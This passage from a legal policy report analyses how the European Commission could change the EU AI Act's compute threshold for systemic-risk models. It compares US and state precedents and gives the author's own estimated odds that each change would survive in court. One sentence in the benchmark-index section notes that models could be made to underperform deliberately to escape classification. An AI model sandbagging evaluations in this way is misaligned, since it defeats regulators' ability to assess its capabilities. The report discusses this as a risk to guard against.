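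If Congress presented the threshold as a national security measure, the courts might be even more lenient. The Harvard Law Review comment points out that even justices who want a stronger doctrine have signalled support for broad delegations where the President has powers of his own. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees with Gorsuch that broad delegations for emergencies and national security invite abuse, but rejects Gorsuch's remedy. A reporting duty for developers of models that could help build weapons would fit a national security rationale better than the AI Act's rules, which are concerned with the EU market and society as a whole.

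### Who can change the US thresholds

President Biden set the first federal compute threshold by executive order, which made it easy to change or abolish. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. These figures were provisional until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the Secretary was to update regularly after consulting other departments. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial capacity for national defence, which contains no compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made a final reporting rule.

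In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which contained a power close to the one in Article 51(3). The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to take precautions against "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a cyberattack or a biological weapon. From 2027 a state agency could have replaced the 10^26 figure by regulation, taking account of factors such as the compute used for models that were reasonably likely to cause such harm. The $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation, so the agency could not have brought in models that cost less by lowering the compute threshold. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

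Its successor, Senate Bill 53, became law in September 2025. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. No agency can change these figures. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, which Article 51(3) does not address. The recommendations have no legal effect until the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it.

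New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations as well. After amendments that brought it closer to the California law, it also applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but only the legislature appears able to change the threshold.

California's choice in SB 53 was probably political, since the state's constitution would have allowed more delegation. The federal nondelegation doctrine does not bind state legislatures. Under California's own test, a law is invalid if it leaves "fundamental policy" decisions to others or gives inadequate direction for carrying them out. In the leading case, *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), a proposed local law would have required the city of Alhambra to pay its firefighters at least the average of what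 the city and the county of Los Angeles paid theirs. Opponents said that Alhambra would be handing its wage policy to Los Angeles. The California Supreme Court disagreed, because the voters would be making the fundamental decision that pay should match, and Los Angeles had its own reasons not to pay too much.

SB 1047 would probably have passed this test. The legislature had decided which harms to prevent and what developers had to do, and the agency would have adjusted one of the two criteria for coverage. *Kugler* would also help defend a law that set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the largest training run. Critics of such a law could object that the leading developer would be deciding which of its rivals were covered, but a developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training to get a better model, and would hardly do so just to shift a legal threshold.

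Banking offers a federal example of a legislature changing a threshold itself. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The Fed could raise the threshold for some of those standards, but not all, if a council of regulators recommended it. Many in Congress came to think that $50 billion was too low, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. It let the Fed apply the standards to individual banks between $100 billion and $250 billion if the Fed judged this necessary for financial stability or the bank's soundness.

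That design resembles the AI Act's combination of a presumption and a power to designate, and it shows how much the default rules matter. With about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank was large enough for the Fed to apply tougher rules, but the Fed had mostly applied the lighter ones. Congress also took eight years to change the threshold. Training runs grow much faster than banks, and at the rates in the study by Erben and colleagues they would have become tens of thousands of times bigger in that time.

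| Instrument | Starting threshold | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked in 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Secretary of Commerce |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million | State agency, but only the compute figure |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Apparently only the legislature |
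| Dodd-Frank Act | $50 billion, then $250 billion in assets | Congress, with some room for the Fed below the line |
| AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

### Guidance and reserved subjects

Under US federal law, whether Congress may delegate a power depends mainly on how much guidance it gives. EU law also requires guidance, through the specificity requirement, but it reserves the essential elements of a law for the legislature, however good the guidance is. The results can differ for both important and trivial powers.

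If a legislature let an agency decide whether developers of advanced models should have any safety duties, and attached three pages of criteria, a US court would probably uphold the law on the basis of those criteria. The Court of Justice would probably treat the decision as an essential element that the legislature cannot delegate. A power to change the two-week notification period "as appropriate" is too vague for EU law, but it would face little risk of being struck down in the United States, because Congress needs to give agencies little guidance on small matters.

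Article 51(3) lies between these examples. In a US court, the parties would argue over whether "state of the art" gives the agency enough guidance. In an EU court, a challenger could accept that it does and still argue that only Parliament and the Council may choose which developers to regulate. This argument is the biggest threat to a large change in the threshold, and US federal law has no real equivalent outside the dissents.

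The dissents come close to the EU's essential-elements rule. Gorsuch wrote that some choices belong to Congress alone, including a tax's rate or at least a cap on the amount collected, which makes a tax rate much like an essential element. California's test is also closer to the EU's because it bans delegating fundamental policy and requires adequate direction, though the state's courts rarely find a breach.

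The EU and US also differ in what the legislature can do after it delegates a power. Either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act on its own. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision on its own. Under the Congressional Review Act, both chambers can reject a new regulation, but the President can veto their resolution and will usually support a rule made by his own administration. Congress would therefore normally need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto and reject an agency's new threshold. This gives it a practical reason to keep a contested threshold in the statute even when the courts would allow it to delegate the decision.

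US and EU courts both prefer to interpret a delegation narrowly rather than strike it down. I-CONnect's *Nondelegation Nonrevolution* describes the ruling on the FCC's fund as a choice of statutory interpretation over constitutional upheaval. EU judges could likewise interpret "state of the art" narrowly, but they could also find that a particular threshold undid the legislature's choice and therefore touched an essential element. A US judge would more likely reach the same result by holding that the agency had exceeded its statute.

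## Which threshold changes would probably need legislation

No EU court has ruled on a change to the compute threshold, so the percentages below are this report's rough guesses, inferred from judgments on other Commission acts. Each is the chance that an EU court would uphold the change if somebody with standing challenged it. Only large differences between the percentages, such as fifty points rather than ten, mean much.

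Parliament and the Council could still legislate most of the changes that a court would strike down if made by delegated act, and legislation need not be slow. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows the Omnibus amendments, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 and Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. A delegated act needs about four months for public feedback and objections, plus drafting time. The Omnibus was unusually quick, though, because the deadline for the high-risk rules was approaching. Reopening Article 51 would also let every government and political group propose changes to the rest of the chapter.

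### How many models each number covers

Nobody seems to publish a reliable current count of the models above each threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) used a database kept by the research group Epoch AI to count around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to exceed 10^26. Outside estimates have since put a few models above 10^26, including xAI's Grok 3 from early 2025. In April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months.

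A reasonable guess for late 2026 is several dozen models above 10^25, possibly a few hundred, and between five and a few dozen above 10^26. The Commission should have better figures, because providers have to notify it of these models. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would be the best public source if it were complete.

### Raising the number to 10^26

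The wording of Article 51(3) covers this increase in the threshold, and Erben and colleagues recommend it. A government opposed to it would argue that the Commission had made a political choice by releasing dozens of providers from the duties in Article 55. The Commission could reply that the rules still cover models trained with far less compute than the largest ones, and that it can still designate any model that falls below the new threshold as posing systemic risk.

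That reply was weaker when France first asked for an update. In January 2025 a threshold of 10^26 would have covered no known model, so opponents could have said that the Commission was leaving the presumption with nothing to apply to. The Commission's delay has made that threshold easier to defend, because it would now cover frontier models and some less advanced ones.

The Commission's workload is its best practical reason for the change, but a poor legal one. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues range from 25 to 2,007 models. The unit would have more than one person per model at the low end, and about 56 models per person at the high end. The Commission should still base the act on the growth of training runs, not on its workload.

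The Commission should also address techniques that save compute. Otherwise it would repeat its mistake in the titanium dioxide case, where it ignored an obviously relevant factor. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who reuses an existing model, for example by training a new model on its outputs, can use up to about ten times less compute. Some models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore match others trained with 2 × 10^26. The Commission could respond that it will designate such models individually. With that explanation on record, the increase has about an 85% chance of being upheld.

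### Lowering the number to 10^24

The same figures are the best evidence for a lower threshold. If reuse cuts training compute by a factor of ten, a threshold of 10^25 misses some models that are as capable as the ones it covers. Article 51(3) also lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for a change.

A presumption should be true of the typical model it covers. Reuse shows that some models at 10^24 FLOP may be very capable, but the largest training runs now exceed 10^26, so a model at 10^24 used less than 1% of their compute. Most such models are probably old, small or both. Their providers would have to notify the Commission and argue that their model is an exception, even though the typical model covered by the lower threshold would be harmless. A court could well find that requirement disproportionate.

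Erben and colleagues mention excluding older systems by adding a condition on a model's development date. That would make a lower threshold more sensible, but the Commission probably couldn't add it, because a date is not among the thresholds listed in Article 51. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) list release date among the criteria the legislature could use to limit the systemic-risk class, and they want the Act to state such criteria explicitly.

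Whether the change would survive a court challenge depends mostly on what "state of the art" means. There is perhaps a 20% chance that a court would tie the threshold to a fixed level of capability, in which case the change would probably stand. If the threshold has to follow the most advanced models, the change has perhaps a 10% chance of standing. Its overall chance is about 25%.

### ESM3, a model that 10^24 would not catch

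ESM3 is a biological model that designs proteins. The user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. It comes in three sizes, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the other two only through an interface with safety filters.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They call these ratings subjective and cite researchers who doubt that such tools add much real-world risk. Still, supporters of a lower threshold would like it to cover models like ESM3.

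Qureshi and colleagues report 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute for its smallest version, which is almost certainly a mix-up. Erben and colleagues estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token of training data. For the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, this formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. For the largest version, it gives 4.5 × 10^23, which is within a factor of 2.4 of the reported figure, so that figure probably belongs to the largest version.

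This matters for a threshold of 10^24 because the largest version would be only 7% above it on the reported figure and well below it on the formula. Erben and colleagues note that two ways of estimating the compute of the same training run can differ by a factor of two. The open version, which is the easiest to misuse, would be at less than a hundredth of the threshold.

Even a much lower threshold would not settle whether Article 51 covers ESM3, because the article applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it used more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 works with proteins, and the guidelines exclude models built specifically for physical systems. The Act itself is less clear. One recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a lot of data, shows significant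 generality, which would include even the smallest ESM3. Another gives text, audio, images and video as examples of the content that general-purpose models generate.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission read the definition more broadly, revise its guidelines and then designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b). The Commission could try this without new legislation, but a court would make the final decision on whether a protein model performs "a wide range of distinct tasks". If the court decided that it doesn't, the legislature would have to act, for instance by allowing the Commission to designate models that aren't general-purpose, because Article 51(3) doesn't let the Commission amend the definition.

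### Raising the number until no model qualifies

A threshold of 10^28 FLOP would be far above every known training run, so it would effectively repeal the presumption. The Commission could argue that the systemic-risk class would still exist, since models could enter it through benchmarks or designation. The chance that a delegated act could lawfully set this threshold is about 5%.

A threshold of 10^27 is harder to judge. At the growth rates used earlier, the largest runs would now be between about 6 × 10^26 and slightly more than 10^27, so the presumption might cover one or two models or none. The definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced "models", which suggests a group rather than a single model. The Commission could use the notifications it has received to show how many models would still be covered. If only one or two were, the increase would have perhaps a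 30% chance of being upheld.

### The separate power in Article 52(4)

Article 52(4) empowers the Commission to amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating" the criteria for designating a model. The criteria in the annex are:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, which the estimated cost, time or energy use of training may also indicate
- the kinds of input and output, such as biological sequences, and state-of-the-art thresholds for each kind
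- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach, with a high impact on the EU market presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

The procedure is the same as for Article 51(3), so Parliament and the Council can object. A new criterion has a much smaller legal effect, because it doesn't put any model in the class. The Commission still has to decide for each model that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a), and the provider can challenge that decision in court. It would be hard to argue that a list of factors to consider is an essential element of the Act.

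The power to amend the annex is looser than the one in Article 51(3), since it doesn't require changes to reflect the state of the art or state any other aim. A challenger could argue that it is too vague under Article 290 TFEU, but the annex's opening words probably resolve this by explaining that the criteria serve to establish equivalence.

The Commission may also have no power to add new criteria. Article 7, on high-risk systems, lets it amend a list by "adding or modifying" entries, but in Article 52(4) the legislature chose the words "specifying and updating" for the criteria already in the annex. There is about a 90% chance that the Commission can refine the existing criteria by delegated act, and a lower chance that it can add new ones.

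For biological models, a separate compute figure would be better than a lower general threshold. The Commission could specify a figure for models that work with biological sequences, as President Biden's executive order did in the United States, and leave the threshold for language models unchanged. It could then designate a model above that figure, provided the model was general-purpose.

The route cannot release any model from the compute presumption, so it does not help those who want a higher threshold. It also requires a separate decision for each model, which is slow for a small unit. If the Commission wrote into the annex that any model above 10^24 FLOP is presumed equivalent, it would create a second compute presumption with a lower number, which would face the same objections as lowering the first.

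### Reinforcement learning, inference and reused models

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and developers adjust its parameters to favour the successful ones. Article 51(2) already covers the computation this uses, because it refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The Commission only needs to explain how to count it.

The counting method matters because producing the attempts can take far more compute than adjusting the parameters. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from it took about 10^11. A count that covered only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include both, since the moves were generated for that model and would be of little use for training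 another.

Whether post-training compute counts toward the threshold already matters for language models. DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's training compute on post-training, which improved the model's reasoning. With the same split, a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would reach 1.1 × 10^25 in total and cross the 10^25 threshold. If the Commission's guidelines counted post-training compute, a court would probably agree (about 85% likely), although it would interpret Article 51(2) for itself.

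Compute used after training, called inference compute, is different. Some models give better answers when they use more of it on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is optimal can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, and they recommend that the EU take inference compute into account.

"Computation used for its training" cannot easily include computation used to answer a customer's question, though the argument for counting it is sensible as policy. Inference compute also isn't a fixed property of a model, since one customer may let it work for a second and another for an hour. Adding it to the total in Article 51(2) would therefore change what the law measures, and there is about a 15% chance that a court would accept that.

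The Commission would do better to treat inference compute as an "indicator" under Article 51(1)(a), since it may supplement the indicators by delegated act. It could require evaluators to test models with generous inference budgets to show what the models can do at their best. This approach has about a 65% chance of being lawful. The remaining doubt is whether an indicator that depends on how customers use a model measures the model's capabilities.

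Pistillo and Villalobos also want regulators to consider the compute saved by reusing a model, up to a factor of ten. In the simplest version, a model trained from an existing one with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^25. But Article 51(2) covers the computation a developer used, not what it would have used without the existing model, so a multiplier like this would also need legislation.

### A benchmark index

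The index by Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) in the JRC's collection combines a model's scores on general benchmarks and compares the result with a reference model's. The Commission could adopt it in a separate delegated act under its power to supplement benchmarks and indicators. This would have about a 75% chance of being lawful if the index were an additional way for models to enter the systemic-risk class.

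The choice of reference model would be the part most open to legal challenge. If the Commission picked one of the most advanced current models, it would be applying the definition in Article 3(64). If it picked a model from 2023 and kept it, the index would measure a fixed level of capability, and models that no longer match the most advanced ones would stay in the class. A court could then reject the index for the same reason it could reject a threshold of 10^24.

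The choice of benchmarks could also cause trouble. The proposal includes HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems on which leading models were already scoring above 90% by 2024. The legal purpose of a benchmark here is to separate the most advanced models from the rest, and it can't do that once nearly every good model gets nearly full marks. Developers might also deliberately make their models underperform to stay out of the systemic-risk class, and Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss measures against this.

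One proposal is to update the method every six months. The objection period for a delegated act can also last six months, so each version could be out of date before it entered into force. The Commission could avoid this by fixing the method in the delegated act and choosing the tests and reference models for each evaluation. It would have to divide these carefully, because the General Court annulled the DSA fee decisions after the Commission had put the main features of a method in the wrong kind of act.

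Replacing compute with the index, as Germany seemed to want, is much riskier. The Commission may amend the number in paragraph 2, but the presumption there is based on compute, and replacing compute would discard the legislature's choice entirely. The chance that a delegated act could lawfully do this is about 15%. Adding a minimum score to the compute threshold is a little safer because it keeps the compute condition, but a low score could still cancel the presumption.

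### Reach and spending

Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose a trigger based on the number of people who interact directly with a model, whether through an app or other software that calls it. They are concerned with risks such as bias, which can become systemic when very many people use a model, even if it is far from the technological frontier.

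That is a good reason to regulate widely used models, but it doesn't fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues would prefer to read this phrase as including common problems such as large-scale discrimination, but they conclude that the Act requires the risk to be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. They call the restriction a conceptual error and think the DSA handles systemic risk better, because it covers large platforms whether or not their technology is advanced.

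If that reading of the current law is right, a rule that put every model with, say, 45 million users into the systemic-risk class would contradict the definition. The Commission would also have no number to amend, since Article 51 contains no user threshold. Such a rule would have about a 10% chance of being upheld. Updating Annex XIII's figure of 10,000 business users is safer, because reach is already a criterion there. The Commission would still have a weak legal case if it designated a model of ordinary capability *only* because it was popular. It would have to rely on the word "impact" in Article 51(1)(b), and the provider would cite the definition.

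A spending test would cover all of a developer's models once the company spent more than a set amount on AI, regardless of each model's compute. It would be harder to avoid by splitting work among several models, and companies already keep accounts. But Article 51 classifies individual models, and a developer's total spending is a poor guide to any one of them. The test would cover a small translation model from a company that spends heavily on AI but miss an excellent model from one that spends little.

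Hacker and colleagues list provider size among the criteria that the legislature could choose for practical reasons, such as sparing small companies. The Commission doesn't have that freedom, so a developer-level test adopted by delegated act has about a 5% chance of being valid. By contrast, Annex XIII already accepts a model's own training cost as an indication of compute, and the Commission could specify under Article 52(4) how to estimate that cost.

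### A formula or a schedule

A formula could automatically tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its compute, so that it would never be far out of date. Erben and colleagues list this option but warn that developers couldn't plan as easily, the formula might not reflect algorithmic improvements, and leading companies could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

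Suppose the threshold were set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, and that run used 10^27 FLOP. If a company then announced a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 without any decision by the Commission or Parliament. All models between the two figures would lose the presumption, possibly including the company's own earlier ones.

The main legal problem with a formula is that Article 51(3) seems to require a fresh decision for each new number. The DSA uses a formula for platform users, but the legislature wrote that one. The chance is about 35%.

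A schedule would avoid most of this. The delegated act could state both figures, setting the threshold at 10^26 now and 4 × 10^26 a year later. Parliament and the Council would see both before the act took effect, and developers could plan around them. The objection is that the later figure would reflect a forecast and not the state of the art, but Erben and colleagues themselves recommend setting the threshold high enough to allow for expected growth. If the Commission promised to review the forecast before each step, the schedule would have about a 60% chance of being lawful.

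Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a permanent regulatory body, which would build its own expertise. The AI Office could do that work now, but it could not change the threshold, because Article 290 gives that power to the Commission. Every new threshold would have to go through the normal procedure.

### Tests by an outside body

The classic case on delegating powers to outside bodies is *Meroni*, Case 9/56, which the Court of Justice decided in 1958. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had delegated the running of a scrap metal price scheme to organisations set up under private law. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the payments it had to make. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can review their use against objective criteria, but not a discretion wide enough to amount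 to making economic policy.

The distinction is easy to apply to benchmarks. A laboratory that runs the Commission's chosen tests and reports the scores is carrying out a defined task, and anyone can repeat the tests. An organisation that decides which tests count, how to weight them and which score puts a model in the class is making policy. The Commission could probably hire the laboratory (about an 80% chance), but there is only about a 10% chance that it could delegate the policy choices.

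In 2014 the Court took a more permissive view when it upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to restrict short selling in emergencies. But the legislature had given that power directly to an EU agency and limited it with detailed conditions. Article 51(3) empowers only the Commission.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that a group of experts from several disciplines oversee the selection of benchmarks. This is compatible with *Meroni* if the group advises and the Commission decides. But if a delegated act referred to a private benchmark "as updated from time to time", the benchmark's owner could change the legal test by publishing a new version. The Commission could prevent this by naming a fixed version.

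### Exemptions and the right to rebut

Exempting providers who publish their models' parameters from the presumption would probably need legislation, because Article 51(3) does not mention exemptions and the state of the art gives no reason to treat two equally capable models differently. Supporters can argue that openness helps researchers find flaws and helps smaller companies compete. But an exemption could also favor the version of a model with fewer safeguards, as it would with ESM3, whose open version is the one without safety filters.

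When the legislature wants to let the Commission relax duties, it writes that power into the law, as it did in the Omnibus. According to the text in *AI Act Documents*, the Commission may limit certain duties for high-risk systems only where other EU product laws offer equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. Article 51(3) contains nothing similar, so an exemption for open models has about a 5% chance.

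A delegated act exempting European models would have an even weaker legal basis. The Act applies to providers who put models on the EU market wherever they are established, and a delegated act could not change that. This is also the only change listed here that might be unlawful even if made by legislation, since a law favouring European providers would have to comply with the principle of equal treatment and the EU's trade commitments. Raising the threshold for everyone would be a much simpler way for governments to help local firms.

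Removing the right to rebut the presumption would put every model above the threshold in the systemic-risk class. This would spare the Commission many arguments with providers. But the right is in Article 52(2), which Article 51(3) doesn't allow the Commission to amend, and losing it would seriously affect providers whose models are harmless. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must present a systemic risk, as well as have high-impact capabilities, to be classified. On that reading, automatic classification would also conflict with the purpose of the class. The chance that a delegated act could lawfully remove the right is below 5%.

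Removing the word "exceptionally" from Article 52(2) to make rebuttal easier would also need legislation. The Commission could make rebuttal somewhat easier on its own, without a delegated act, by publishing guidelines on the evidence it accepts, such as low scores on a benchmark index. That might satisfy some of the researchers who wanted a routine way to contest the presumption.

### From safest to most exposed

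For the changes with less than an even chance, the Commission would be wiser to propose legislation. The estimates remain the author's inferences.

| Change | Basis the Commission would use | Main weakness | Chance of surviving a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining the Annex XIII criteria, including reach and training cost | Article 52(4) | The power has no stated aim | 90% |
| Raising the threshold to 10^26 | Article 51(3), amending | Releases many providers from their duties | 85% |
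| Counting reinforcement learning | Article 51(2), explained in guidelines | Guidelines are not binding | 85% |
| Outside laboratory runs the Commission's tests | Article 51(3), supplementing | The laboratory must have no real discretion | 80% |
| Benchmark index as an additional route | Article 51(3), supplementing | Choice of tests and reference model | 75% |
| Inference compute as an indicator | Article 51(3), supplementing | Depends on how customers use the model | 65% |
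| Schedule of rising thresholds | Article 51(3), amending | Relies on a forecast | 60% |
| Automatic formula | Article 51(3), amending | Avoids later objections by Parliament and the Council | 35% |
| Raising the threshold to 10^27 | Article 51(3), amending | May cover one or two models, or none | 30% |
| Lowering the threshold to 10^24 | Article 51(3), amending | Covers mostly models far from the frontier | 25% |
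| Benchmark index instead of compute | Article 51(3), amending | Replaces the legislature's measure | 15% |
| Adding inference compute to the training total | Article 51(3), amending | It is not computation used for training | 15% |
| Automatic trigger based on reach | Article 51(3), supplementing | Conflicts with the definition of systemic risk | 10% |
| Outside body chooses the tests and the pass mark | Article 51(3), supplementing | *Meroni* | 10% |
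| Threshold above every model | Article 51(3), amending | Repeals the presumption in practice | 5% |
| Developer-level spending test | None that fits | Article 51 classifies models, not companies | 5% |
| Exemption for open models | None that fits | Unrelated to the state of the art | 5% |
| Removing the right to rebut | None that fits | The right is in Article 52, outside the power | Below 5% |
| Exemption for European models | None that fits | Unequal treatment, possibly even in legislation | Below 5% |
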